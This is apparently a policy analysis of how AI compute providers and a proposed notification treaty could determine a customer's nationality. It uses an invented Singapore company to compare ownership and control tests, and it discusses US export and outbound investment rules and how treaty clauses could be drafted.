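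The discovery would also settle Meridian's nationality under the 50 percent ownership test. Officials had counted Investco's whole stake for each half-owner, which made Meridian both Chinese and Singaporean. Both halves of Investco would now belong to the Chinese side, giving China 70 percent of Meridian and Malaysia 30. Selling one Investco share to the Singaporean would no longer change the result, since he would be holding it for the founder. Meridian would be only Chinese under the control test, because the founder could decide how both halves voted.

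The US headquarters formula might still miss Meridian, because it does not cover individual owners and the Shenzhen firm itself owns only half of Investco. Drafters could close this gap by adding a person's own shares to those of any company he controls.

Under Singapore's rules, Investco should tell the registry that its shareholder is a nominee and whom he represents. A provider could then at least see that he is a nominee and ask for the name. If Investco didn't disclose this, the best clues would be who had paid for the Singaporean's shares and where he sent the dividends. His bank might know, but Meridian's provider would have no right to ask it.

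## What a compute provider can check

Meridian's provider can ask Meridian almost anything and refuse the contract if it dislikes the answers, but it cannot question the Singaporean's bank. How much it asks will depend on the size of the rental. A student who wants one chip for an afternoon can open a cloud account with an email address and a payment card, while a company that wants a thousand chips for three years will spend weeks negotiating. The provider may be borrowing heavily to buy those chips, so it has a commercial reason to find out who will be paying for them.

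### From sign-up to renewal

The provider would start by asking Meridian for a registration certificate, lists of directors and shareholders, recent accounts, a chart of its corporate group and identity documents for whoever signs. A compliance officer can compare these with public registers. Singapore's registry sells an extract that names a private company's directors and shareholders for a few dollars. Meridian's extract would list the Shenzhen firm, Investco and the Malaysian fund as shareholders. Investco's would show that the Shenzhen firm holds half its shares. Within an hour or so, the officer could apply the 50 percent ownership test, but would not know whether the Singaporean really owns his half of Investco.

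The officer could ask for the shareholders' agreement to find out about the Shenzhen firm's special rights. Meridian might refuse, since such agreements also contain prices and exit terms. It might instead offer a signed statement of any special rights. This is weaker evidence, though a false statement could give the provider grounds to end the contract.

Commercial databases, such as those of Kharon and WireScreen, combine company records from many countries, so the officer doesn't have to search a Chinese or Malaysian register. They can still repeat a register's mistakes, and two databases that name the same owner may both have copied the same filing.

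The credit check may reveal more than the identity check. A small company with few assets cannot credibly promise tens of millions of dollars a year, so the provider will probably want a large deposit or a guarantee from a richer company, usually the parent, whose name then goes in the provider's files. A front company would rather pay the deposit, so the officer should ask whose money it is. A large payer does not necessarily control the company, though. It may only be a customer, as Alibaba's subsidiary Apex seems to have been at Megaspeed.

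Once the chips are running, the provider can see things that are in no register, such as which bank account pays each invoice, who calls when a machine fails and which internet addresses people log in from. An internet address gives a rough location, but a virtual private network can disguise it by passing the traffic through a computer elsewhere. Many companies use one for ordinary security reasons, so a hundred engineers in Shenzhen might all appear to be in one Singapore office. Their working hours would not reveal their location, because China, Singapore and Malaysia share a time zone, but their holidays might. If the support calls stop in the first week of October, when most Chinese offices close and Singapore's do not, the engineers are probably in China.

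Even accurate login records are weak evidence of a customer's nationality under most of the tests, since engineers in Shenzhen could work for a company that a Singaporean owns and runs from Singapore.

| What the provider can see | Test it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registration certificate | Place of incorporation | The founders chose the place |
| Shareholder lists for each company in the chain | Ownership threshold, ultimate parent | Nominees and closed registers |
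| Shareholders' agreement | Control | The customer may withhold it |
| Parent guarantee | Ultimate parent | A front company can pay a deposit instead |
| Source of payments | Control, weakly | Lenders and customers also pay |
| Where the negotiating executives work | Headquarters | The real decision-makers may stay away |
| Login locations | None directly, though they suggest who uses the chips | Private networks hide them |

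At renewal, the provider can compare years of payments and support calls with the customer's original answers. If Meridian described itself as a Singapore laboratory but every call came from Shenzhen, the officer should ask why. A sales team may not want to press a customer that has always paid on time.

### What only a government can learn

Governments can consult ownership registers that are closed to providers, as well as tax, immigration and bank records, and their police can search an office. They can also compare customers across providers. If a Beijing group used ten Singapore companies to rent compute from ten providers, each provider could check its client carefully and still see only a small, unremarkable company. An official with all ten files might notice that the companies shared a director, or that one account paid all the invoices.

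A government may also know things it will not tell the provider. If officials learned from an intercepted message that Meridian's Singaporean shareholder was a nominee, they might accept a wrong notice rather than reveal how they knew.

### Proposals to make providers ask

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that AI compute providers check their customers as banks do. The checks would apply only above a compute threshold, which the US government would set and adjust as the technology changed, so most cloud users would never notice them. Providers would verify the identities of customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. One aim was to close the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. Egan and Heim also thought the checks would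 let officials act against one user without cutting off a whole country.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) gives compute providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by limiting access. A provider can do some of this verification without reading a customer's data, because the number of chips and their pattern of use can help distinguish training a large model from running a finished one. This could support a line on the notice for declared use, but it would not help establish the customer's nationality.

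BIS proposed a version of these checks in January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to report when foreigners trained certain large models. BIS had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration ended a year later. In May 2025, BIS took a narrower approach and warned chip suppliers that they might need a license if they knew a cloud company would train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction on behalf of customers headquartered in China.

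The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote access rule of November 2026 introduced much of the checking. It requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to vet their customers thoroughly and look for "direct or indirect ownership or control" by anyone from a D:5 country or Macau. The checks mainly establish whether someone needs a license for chips, whereas Egan and Heim had wanted providers to give the government a view of the largest users.

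The license requirement also covers "indirect" access to compute, so a provider that sells to a reseller has to consider the reseller's customers. American firms with Chinese owners have leased or sold Nvidia chips to other companies in South-East Asia, according to CBS News findings summarized in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia sells advanced AI chips to US firms owned by Chinese companies* (2026). A supplier could check such a firm's American registration and Chinese owners quite easily, but might have to rely on the firm's own account of its customers.

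### What counts as knowledge

The license requirement depends on the supplier's "knowledge," which includes awareness that something is very likely true. Officials can infer this awareness when someone consciously disregards known facts or avoids asking.

Suppose the Shenzhen firm emails Meridian's technical requirements to a salesperson at the provider, who deletes the message so the compliance office won't see it. BIS calls this "self-blinding" and tells companies not to do it. If the provider then needs to transfer chips for the contract, it cannot safely claim ignorance. But if Meridian forged a letter saying that all its managers worked in Singapore, and nothing else looked odd, the provider would probably lack knowledge.

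Morrison Foerster points out that the test is what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction, so a later discovery does not make an earlier shipment unlawful under this provision.

BIS's general guidance has long let exporters accept a customer's statements unless they see a warning sign or a rule expressly requires them to check. The remote access rule appears to require checking. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, reports that the rule also presumes an exporter knows of a forbidden use when a foreign data center will not or cannot disclose its ownership. An honest data center with an anonymous investor could then face the same presumption as a dishonest one. On this description, the presumption concerns only the data center's owners, so a data center with well-known owners and an obscure customer would fall under the ordinary definition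 of knowledge.

The older BIS warning signs, or "red flags," include a customer that will not explain what the goods are for, has little business background, or offers cash for an expensive item that buyers normally finance. BIS added eight more in a chip rule of December 2024, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. One is a new customer whose senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. In its May 2025 guidance on smuggling, BIS also told sellers to check whether a customer was founded after October 2022, when the chip controls began, and whether a data center had enough power and cooling for its order.

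A provider would have had reason to question Megaspeed on several of these grounds, but the same is true of many honest startups. A new AI laboratory, for example, may have no products, no revenue and $200 million from investors to spend on compute.

### An inquiry wider than the license

The due diligence covers ownership and control, but the license depends on headquarters. These invented customers, all renting above the threshold, show how the two can diverge:

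| Customer | Does the inquiry find ownership or control from China? | License needed because of headquarters? |
|---|---|---|
| Run from Singapore; a Beijing group owns all of it | Yes | Yes |
| Run from Singapore; a Beijing group owns 30 percent and has no special rights | Yes, a minority stake | No |
| Run from Singapore; a woman living in Shenzhen owns all of it | Yes | No, on the formula's wording |
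| Run from Shanghai; an American group owns all of it | No | Yes |

BIS probably tells suppliers to ask about ownership because the chain of owners leads to the ultimate parent. But a supplier that asks will sometimes find a Chinese stake and still not know whether it needs a license. A cautious supplier might then apply anyway or drop the customer. Suppliers can also miss an American-owned company in Shanghai unless they separately ask where the company's managers work.

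Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* noted that BIS still did not explain how to locate a headquarters when it corrected its October 2023 chip rules. A supplier can therefore search a customer's ownership thoroughly and remain unsure where the customer is headquartered, which is the one fact on which the license depends.

A notification treaty could make better use of the extra information by letting the provider report the 30 percent stake on the form without having to decide whether it makes the customer Chinese.

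### Who pays for a wrong answer

A provider can miss a disguised customer, or it can wrongly attribute an independent one to another state. Stricter screening reduces the first error but increases the second. When disguised customers are rare, even a fairly good screen will mostly flag honest ones. For illustration, suppose providers screen 200 large rentals, of which ten belong to disguised customers. If they flag eight of the ten, but also one in ten of the honest customers, they will have 27 suspects, 19 of them innocent, and will still miss two disguised customers.

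Under a licensing system, the 19 honest customers may wait months for chips or lose them. A provider that loses a major customer may still have to pay for reserved power, construction work and interest, as Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith explains in AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026).

The two disguised customers can also lead to large fines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, or $200 million for $100 million of chips. BIS says the Commerce Department will watch for host countries that tolerate evasion of the remote access rule, and may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements.

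Some lenders want the provider to bear more of this risk. Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase added terms to a proposed loan that would make Bridge Data Centres, a Singapore-based operator, responsible for following US chip rules. Dina (2026), in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*, reports that the banks could call a default if they found a breach. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said their firms had not changed their terms, so the practice was not yet widespread in mid-November.

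Under a notification system, a wrongly attributed customer keeps its chips and can ask for a correction. Missing a customer mainly harms other governments, which rely on a false record although they had no part in the check. Unless the treaty punishes careless checks, the provider loses almost nothing and would have little reason to look beyond what the customer wrote on the form.

A wrong notice could still be costly if lenders saw it. A bank that read "China" beside Meridian's name might delay a loan to the provider even though the rental was legal. This is a reason to keep notices confidential and to record when an attribution is uncertain.

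### The delayed loans and the move to Chinese chips

Bloomberg reported on November 25, 2026 that banks and funds had slowed or paused financing for Asian data centers serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. According to Faisal's summary, the report put four affected loans at a total of $7.8 billion. Bridge's loan accounts for $6.6 billion. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, was seeking $480 million, and Digital Halo, which has a data center in Malaysia, was seeking $372 million. *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, reports that a private credit fund declined to support a $300 million loan for a Thai data center. This is probably the fourth loan, since it would bring the total to about $7.75 billion.

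Nobody had reported a cancelled deal. Asia-Pacific borrowers had raised $36.9 billion for data centers in 2026 by December 2, up 45 percent from 2025, according to Dealogic figures in AsiaOne. The delays are serious for the companies concerned, but they are not a general retreat.

The lenders are worried about whether the operators will get licenses. Uncertainty about customers' nationality does not seem to be the main reason the loans have stalled, since Bridge's customers include ByteDance and Digital Halo's include Alibaba, and nobody disputes that both groups have their headquarters in China. AsiaOne describes another stalled loan, of up to $3.1 billion, for the Indonesian company Zankore. Its lenders want to know whether it can legally import the chips and use them in Indonesia, one of the five countries where most buyers now need a license whoever their customers are.

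Lenders are also asking whether PaleBlueDot, a Californian company, needs a license for a site in South Korea that is meant to serve the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. Having an American headquarters does not exempt a provider from the license requirement when its customer is Chinese. Xiaohongshu's nationality is fairly clear, so the answer may depend on how much compute it rents and whether it uses the chips to recommend posts, a use that BIS exempts.

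Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to four people cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Shift 2027 Nvidia Budgets to Homegrown Chips*, adds that they had not settled the amounts, though Tencent was considering moving as much as half. They were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the new rules. These companies know that the rules treat them as Chinese, so a clearer definition would not have changed their plans.

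If Tencent replaces a lease in Malaysia with Chinese chips in its own data center in China, treaty notices about foreign rentals will show its compute falling, even though it may be growing.

### When the shares are sold

A provider that identifies a customer correctly at signing may be wrong a year later if the customer's ownership has changed. Such a change is much easier to miss than the replacement of one customer with another, which the provider notices because it signs the new contract itself. Dina reports, for example, that Bridge replaced Megaspeed with the cloud company Zenlayer in early 2026 and told its lenders in a memo.

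Meridian's classification could change without any change in its own register. If the Shenzhen firm sold one share of Investco to the Singaporean, Investco's register would change, but Meridian's would still list the same three shareholders. The provider would therefore have to monitor every company in the chain. This is feasible in Singapore, where a transfer of shares in a private company takes effect only when the registry records it. Where the register is not public, the provider has to rely on the customer to report changes.

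Purush expects data center operators to start asking customers to report changes in ownership or use. An honest customer could easily agree to this but might fail to report a change because it didn't know about it. Meridian would know if the Malaysian fund sold its stake, but it might not know if another investor quietly took over the fund. A new veto right or an option to buy shares might appear only in a private agreement.

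The provider can look for signs of a change between scheduled checks, such as a different company starting to pay the invoices or most of the directors resigning in the same week. Databases can also send alerts when a registry entry changes. None of this costs much for a provider with a handful of very large customers.

Suppose a Beijing group bought a Singapore customer that was already renting above the threshold. Under the remote access rule, the provider might need a license from the day of the sale, because its data center would then be serving a company with a Chinese parent. Although the provider had no part in the sale, it would have to consider suspending a customer that had kept its commitments. Under a notification treaty, it would only have to amend the notice. But if the provider checked ownership once a year and the sale took place the day after a check, the wrong state could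 stay on record for almost twelve months, long enough to train a large model.

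## Writing the definition into a treaty

A notification treaty can define nationality more broadly than an export ban can, because a mistaken notice harms a customer far less than a refused license. If officials list China as a nationality of a Singapore startup because a Chinese group owns half of it, the startup mainly faces extra paperwork and some loss of privacy.

This argument depends on notices continuing to place little burden on customers. Customers have reason to doubt that they will, because a notice reveals their business plans and a government could later use it to refuse them chips.

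### What a notice could cost a customer

Anyone who knows how many chips a company has rented, and for how long, can estimate the largest model it could train. Drafters can limit what notifications reveal by having officials report the size of a rental in bands, such as 1,000 to 3,000 chips, and by sending customers' names only to the treaty body and the states concerned.

The treaty can also let providers report a rental after it has started. Americans who invest in certain Chinese technology companies already report to the US Treasury after the deal has closed, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. A notice that arrived a month into a large training run would still be useful, and nobody could use it to interfere with the rental negotiations.

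The same Treasury program provides some evidence for the fear of later refusals. It began in January 2025 with two categories, investments that Americans must report and more sensitive ones that they may not make. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that the current rules prohibit investments in AI systems with certain uses or above certain levels of training compute, and require only a notice for some others. The rules that the Treasury proposed in October 2026 would prohibit investments in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, so deals that an American can now make by filing a notice would become illegal.

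The notices did not necessarily cause this change. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* attributes it to the speed of AI progress, which made it hard to identify advanced models with a single benchmark. But Rhodium's analysts had also expected the Treasury to start by requiring notices for most biotechnology so it could learn about the risks. The Treasury proposed broad prohibitions instead. Experienced observers evidently see a notice requirement as a possible step toward a ban.

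The Treasury also uses one definition of a Chinese company both for investments that must be reported and for those that are prohibited. Once a broad definition covers a company, officials can prohibit investments in it by reclassifying its technology. Treaty drafters should therefore state that their definition applies only to notices, and that no party may cite a notice as grounds for refusing chips or ending a rental.

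A government could break that promise, or claim to have learned the same facts elsewhere, but customers and other governments would then have less reason to report honestly. The promise matters little to Tencent, since American officials don't need a treaty to find out that Tencent is Chinese. Companies whose Chinese owners are not public have much more to lose from disclosure, and they are the ones other governments most want to identify. A broad definition is still acceptable for notices, but drafters should expect these companies to resist it.

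### Whose compute the published proposals cover

Existing proposals for AI treaties offer little help with defining nationality. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. Each party would have to report runs above 10²² operations before they began, including runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction."

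The draft defines twenty terms, but not "jurisdiction," "customer" or "nationality." A state can have jurisdiction over a place or over a company, so up to four governments could consider themselves responsible for a training run at Glomfjord. Norway has authority over the building, Britain over Nscale and Singapore over Spring. China has authority over ByteDance, which reportedly owns Spring. All four might report the run, or each might leave it to the others.

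This gap would matter less under MIRI's plan than under a notification treaty. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each reported run in writing at the data center, so in practice everyone would know which state was hosting it. Parties would also keep registers of their larger chip clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and would give 14 days' notice before moving any. These entries would not change when a new customer arrived, and nobody would have to report the customer unless it planned a large enough training run.

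Nationality could still matter under MIRI's draft because the agreement would deny non-member states access to AI chips that could help them develop superintelligence. If a company from one of those states rented chips through a Singapore subsidiary, officials would have to decide whether an outsider had gained access, and the draft's definitions would not help them.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, took some of its principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention. That convention suggests why drafters might prefer to avoid defining a company's nationality. Each party must stop people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention prohibits. It must also extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad, but only to "natural persons" (human beings), so the negotiators never had to settle which state a foreign company belonged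 to.

Recent work on verification, such as *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, focuses on locating chips and finding out what they are doing, and leaves the same question open.

### How the US Treasury identifies a Chinese company

The Treasury's investment program is a better model for the definition, because investors filing notices already have to decide whether a foreign company counts as Chinese. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, or roughly five a month, which a small office could read closely. The figure doesn't show how many investors should have filed, and the Treasury says it also monitors unreported deals.

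Congress gave the program a permanent legal basis in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The act combines several tests to define a "covered foreign person." For China, a non-American company qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It was incorporated in China, organized under Chinese law or has its principal place of business there, as a summary on Mondaq explains.
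- It is subject to the direction or control of the Chinese state, of a company or person in China, or of someone associated with the country's political leadership.
- Such owners hold 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly.

The control and ownership conditions extend to members of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The law firm Sidley (2026) notes that Congress left the Treasury to define "direction" and "control."

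The Treasury proposed a broad definition. According to Rhodium Group, a company would count as Chinese if a Chinese government body, company, citizen or permanent resident could direct its management "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise." A company's principal place of business would also include the location of its main business activities, regardless of where it declared its head office to be.

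Rhodium thinks the Treasury probably wants to avoid another case like Manus, in which officials struggled to justify reviewing an American investment after the company moved to Singapore. Moving most of the work out of China would no longer be enough to avoid review. Manus would probably have qualified through control wherever its founders lived, because they were Chinese citizens who ran the company.

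That result may be useful for Manus, but the same wording could cover a Singapore startup whose founder left China fifteen years ago and kept a Chinese passport. The startup would lose its American investors under a prohibition, whereas a notification treaty would only list an additional state for it. Drafters could avoid even that by using the place where a controller lives instead of citizenship.

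The Treasury's current rules also cover some companies that have at least half their revenue, profits or spending in Chinese affiliates. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) notes that Congress replaced this test with the 50 percent ownership rule, with uncertain practical effect. The Treasury's test could identify a Cayman Islands parent whose business was almost entirely in China, and the proposed wording on main business activities should do the same.

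Investors have until December 7, 2026 to comment on the proposal. Congress set a deadline of March 13, 2027 for the final rules, and the existing rules remain in force until then, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

Treaty drafters could not copy the definition word for word. The Treasury only needs to know whether a company has ties to one of a few countries (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia under the proposal), so it never has to decide whether a company is Singaporean or Malaysian. Under a treaty, officials would have to apply the conditions to every state that the customer might be connected to.

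### Meridian under each test

The invented customer Meridian shows how much depends on the choice of test:

| Test | Meridian's nationality |
|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Singapore |
| Declared head office | Singapore |
| Place where senior managers work | Probably China |
| Place of effective management | Singapore or China, depending on the tax authority |
| Headquarters of ultimate parent | Singapore, if only a majority owner counts as a parent |
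| Owners of 50 percent or more, multiplying stakes down the chain | None |
| Owners of 50 percent or more, counting a half-owned company in full | China and Singapore |
| Control | China, and also Singapore if the form has room for several controllers |
| Beneficial owner, at a 25 percent threshold | Singapore, or China if the Singaporean is a nominee |

Drafters could pick one row, rank several rows, accept all the answers or report the underlying facts without choosing a nationality.

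### One decisive test

A single test is the easiest design to explain, and officials in different countries would at least be looking for the same thing. Meridian would be Singaporean under a place-of-incorporation test and Chinese under a control test, though officials would need to read the shareholders' agreement to establish who controls it.

If a treaty defined nationality by a single fact, a customer would have only that fact to change or hide. Drafters would have to choose between a fact that is easy to manipulate, such as where the customer is incorporated, and one that is often unavailable, such as who controls it.

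### A ranked list

Officials could instead apply several tests in a fixed order and stop at the first one that identifies a single state. Many tax treaties do this for people whom two countries claim as residents. The tests are, in order, where the person has a permanent home, where their personal and economic ties are closer, where they usually live, and where they are a citizen.

For compute customers, a sensible order of tests would be control, majority ownership, declared head office and place of incorporation. Incorporation has to come last because it always produces an answer, so officials would never get to any test below it.

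If only powers that an owner can use alone counted as control, Meridian would be Chinese at the first step. But Meridian could change that result by withholding its shareholders' agreement. The provider would then know of no controller and would move on to ownership, where China and Singapore tie if officials count half-owned companies in full. Next, the provider would look at the declared head office and record "Singapore."

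Drafters could prevent this by distinguishing between a test that finds no controller and one that officials cannot complete. An official who had seen the agreement and found no controller could move on to the ownership test. If the official had not seen the agreement, they would record "control unknown" and mark any later answer as provisional.

### Any of these

Under this design, which resembles the Treasury's, officials would list every state that any of the chosen tests identified. Meridian would be listed as both Chinese and Singaporean. Withholding the agreement would not remove China from the list, because the ownership test would still identify it. Selling one share of Investco would not remove China either if the provider had read the agreement, because the Shenzhen firm would still have control.

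Meridian could still keep China off the notice if it sold the share and withheld the agreement, and the provider failed to discover where Meridian's managers worked. That takes more effort than getting around one test, and each step might make a compliance officer suspicious.

The main drawback is that one company can have many nationalities. A company registered in Ireland, run from London, and owned half by a French group and half by a Japanese group would have four. Officials should therefore put the reason beside each nationality. Meridian's entry could be "Singapore: registration, head office, half-owner of Investco. China: managers, half-owner of Investco, control."

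### Reporting the facts

Officials could leave nationality off the form altogether and let each recipient reach its own conclusion. Meridian's notice would then look like this:

| Fact | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Singapore | Registry extract |
| Declared head office | Singapore | Meridian's statement |
| Where senior managers work | Shenzhen | The provider's dealings with them |
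| Shareholders | Shenzhen firm 10 percent, Investco 60, Malaysian fund 30 | Registry extract |
| Owners of Investco | Shenzhen firm 50 percent, Singaporean individual 50 | Registry extract |
| Special rights | Shenzhen firm appoints the chief executive and can veto the budget | Shareholders' agreement |
| Human owners above 25 percent | The Singaporean individual | Meridian's unverified statement |

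American officials could read this and conclude that Meridian was Chinese, while Singapore's could conclude that it was Singaporean, and neither government would have to persuade the other. The two governments could also apply a new test to old notices, which would be impossible if the notices named only a state.

This design requires the most disclosure, because other governments would receive Meridian's private agreement. Small states might not have the staff to interpret hundreds of ownership chains. The treaty body could not publish a total for each state, because nobody would have agreed which rentals to include. If notices went only to the customer's own state, officials would also have to decide the customer's nationality before they knew where to send the form.

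The designs compare as follows, with and without the shareholders' agreement:

| Design | Entry with the agreement | Entry without it |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation only | Singapore | Singapore |
| Control only | China | Unknown |
| Ranked list, treating "unknown" as "none" | China | Singapore |
| Any of these | China and Singapore | China and Singapore |
| Facts only | Recipients decide | Recipients decide, with one line marked "not disclosed" |

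### A clause that combines two designs

The any-of-these rule and the list of facts work well together because the rule would give the treaty body an agreed way to count, and the facts would let a government check an attribution it doubted. Only states named as connected to the customer would need the detailed facts. The others could receive the names of those states and the reasons for naming them.

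A treaty could require the notice to name:

- the state where the customer is registered;
- the state of its declared head office and, if different, the state where its senior managers usually work;
- the home state of anyone who owns half or more of it, counting the stake of a half-owned company in full;
- the home state of anyone who can appoint its chief executive or veto its budget without another owner's consent; and
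- any other state that would have qualified in the previous three years, marked "formerly."

A company's home state would be where it has its headquarters, and a person's would be where they live.

The definition gives reasonably good results in the real cases. Spring's notice would name both Singapore and, if the Financial Times is right about its owner, China. The three-year line would add "formerly China" for Manus and Megaspeed. The notice for TikTok's American venture would name only the United States, so an official worried about the algorithm license would have to find it in the list of facts.

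### Counting each rental once

If Norway and Britain each sent a notice about Glomfjord, and both notices named China and Singapore, a clerk could mistakenly count the same 2,304 chips once for each country named in each notice, for a total of 9,216.

The simplest remedy is to make the host state responsible for notification, and the provider's home state responsible only if the host has not joined the treaty. The provider could also give each rental a reference number that stays the same through corrections and renewals. The treaty body would count each number once in the world total and once for each state connected to it. The state totals would add up to more than the world total, so they should be published under a label such as "chips linked to China," which does not imply that China alone has a claim to them.

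Each corporate group also needs a number, so that officials can add up the leases it has split among its subsidiaries. The treaty body could assign it, because a single provider may deal with only one of the subsidiaries.

### When governments disagree

Each state named on a notice should receive a copy and have a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to object. Its objection would appear beside the entry but would not remove it. Otherwise, a government that wanted to hide a company's compute could deny any connection with the company. Other parties should be able to propose an additional state in the same way, with reasons. The rental would continue during this process.

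Governments may resist the nationality assigned to a company in a notice because they fear its consequences outside the treaty. In an investment arbitration, a company might cite a notice that lists it as Singaporean. In a dispute over residence, a tax office might cite one that lists a company as Chinese. Treaties commonly address such worries with a "without prejudice" clause, which here would state that a notice has no bearing on a company's nationality for tax, sanctions, diplomatic protection or any other purpose.

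Two providers could also classify the same customer differently without any government involvement. Congress has allowed the Treasury to publish a non-exhaustive database of companies that meet its definition, as Mondaq reports. The treaty body could keep a confidential equivalent, so a provider in Malaysia could see how officials had already classified a customer in Norway. The provider would still need to check for changes, or an old mistake could spread to every new notice.

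### Updates and unknown answers

Under MIRI's draft, parties would update their chip registers at least every 90 days. The same interval would suit checks on customers' nationality, since a provider that noticed at its next check that a customer had been sold would correct the entry within about three months of the sale. A provider with five very large customers would make twenty checks a year.

Providers should report some changes promptly. A provider could have 14 days to report after learning that a customer has a new half-owner, a new controller or a relocated management team. The treaty body should keep the old entry with its dates, because a government investigating a model that finished training in March needs to know who owned the customer in February.

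Providers also need permission to admit that they don't know. Without it, they would tend to write down the state of registration, which is always available and may be misleading. But "unknown" can cover quite different situations, so the form should separate them:

| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| None | The provider saw the evidence, and no owner or controller qualifies |
| Not disclosed | The customer refused to answer |
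| Not found | The customer cooperated, but the records were closed or incomplete |

In mid-2023, a provider might have had to write "not found" for the home state of Megaspeed's owner. Other governments would have learned more from that than from "Singapore" alone. A government with access to closed registers could then have searched them for the owner.

Providers might choose "not found" to save themselves work. The treaty could require them to list the registers they searched and the questions they asked, and to try again at the next 90-day check. The treaty body could also compare providers. If one failed to identify the owners of half its customers while others in the same country failed for a tenth, its government should ask why.

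### Arrangements made to avoid a notice

MIRI's draft includes a rule against evasion that drafters could adapt. Parties may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to keep a cluster below the size that requires monitoring. The rule binds governments and concerns hardware, so a version for customers would have to cover companies that split a lease among subsidiaries, sell a stake just before signing or list a nominee as the owner.

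Motive is difficult to prove. The Shenzhen firm might sell one share of Investco to avoid a notice, or because the Singaporean wanted a majority. Many tax treaties deny a benefit if obtaining it was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement, but a tax authority can demand internal emails. A provider can't demand them, and it should not have to decide why its customer sold a share.

Rules that don't depend on motive can handle most cases. Group numbers would expose a split lease. The three-year line would keep China on Meridian's notice as a former nationality even if the Shenzhen firm sold its share and gave up its powers the day before signing. Governments could reserve a purpose test for unforeseen arrangements and use it only to add a state to a notice.

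Nominees are harder to deal with, because the provider may see nothing unusual. A treaty could require each party to make its residents report large foreign rentals that they directed through someone else's company. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury's proposal would put a similar duty on American executives at foreign companies, who would personally have to report any notifiable investment that they knowingly directed. A person who hides behind a nominee might lie, but would then be breaking the law at home. The duty would achieve little if that person's own government wanted the rental to stay hidden.

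### What Beijing and Washington might accept

China has objected strongly to US rules that cover Chinese groups' rentals and subsidiaries abroad. After Washington announced the remote access rule in November 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between "Chinese enterprises and those of other countries" and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). In June, days after BIS confirmed that its chip rules covered foreign subsidiaries, the ministry had called for an end to "discriminatory measures against China" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous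 practices*, 2026).

The complaints in these statements are that Washington singles out China and regulates business in other countries without their consent. None of the statements disputes that the companies concerned are Chinese. A treaty would answer both complaints, because every party would agree to report on the same terms. China itself took a broad view of nationality when it blocked the sale of Manus after the company had moved to Singapore.

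China also has a 50 percent test. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*, issued on October 9, 2025, requires foreign companies to obtain Chinese permits before exporting certain products that contain Chinese rare earths, even if the rare earths make up only 0.1 percent of the product's value. The ministry will in principle refuse permits for buyers on its control lists and for subsidiaries in which a listed company holds 50 percent or more of the shares. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* calls this test an "Affiliates Rule," the name of the American rule that BIS had adopted ten days earlier.

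The resemblance is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. China may have adopted the threshold mainly for bargaining. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a commerce ministry spokesman presented the controls partly as a response to the American rule. Both rules also depend on listing, not nationality. Still, Chinese officials would find it awkward to argue that attributing a half-owned subsidiary to its parent is unreasonable in principle.

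The U.S. and Chinese governments both use a threshold of "50 percent or more," so a stake of exactly half is enough. BIS adds together the stakes of different listed owners and traces them through chains of companies. The Chinese notice refers to a parent's holding in a subsidiary and gives no instructions for combining owners or tracing indirect stakes. If a treaty adopted the threshold without specifying how to count stakes, Beijing and Washington could classify Meridian differently.

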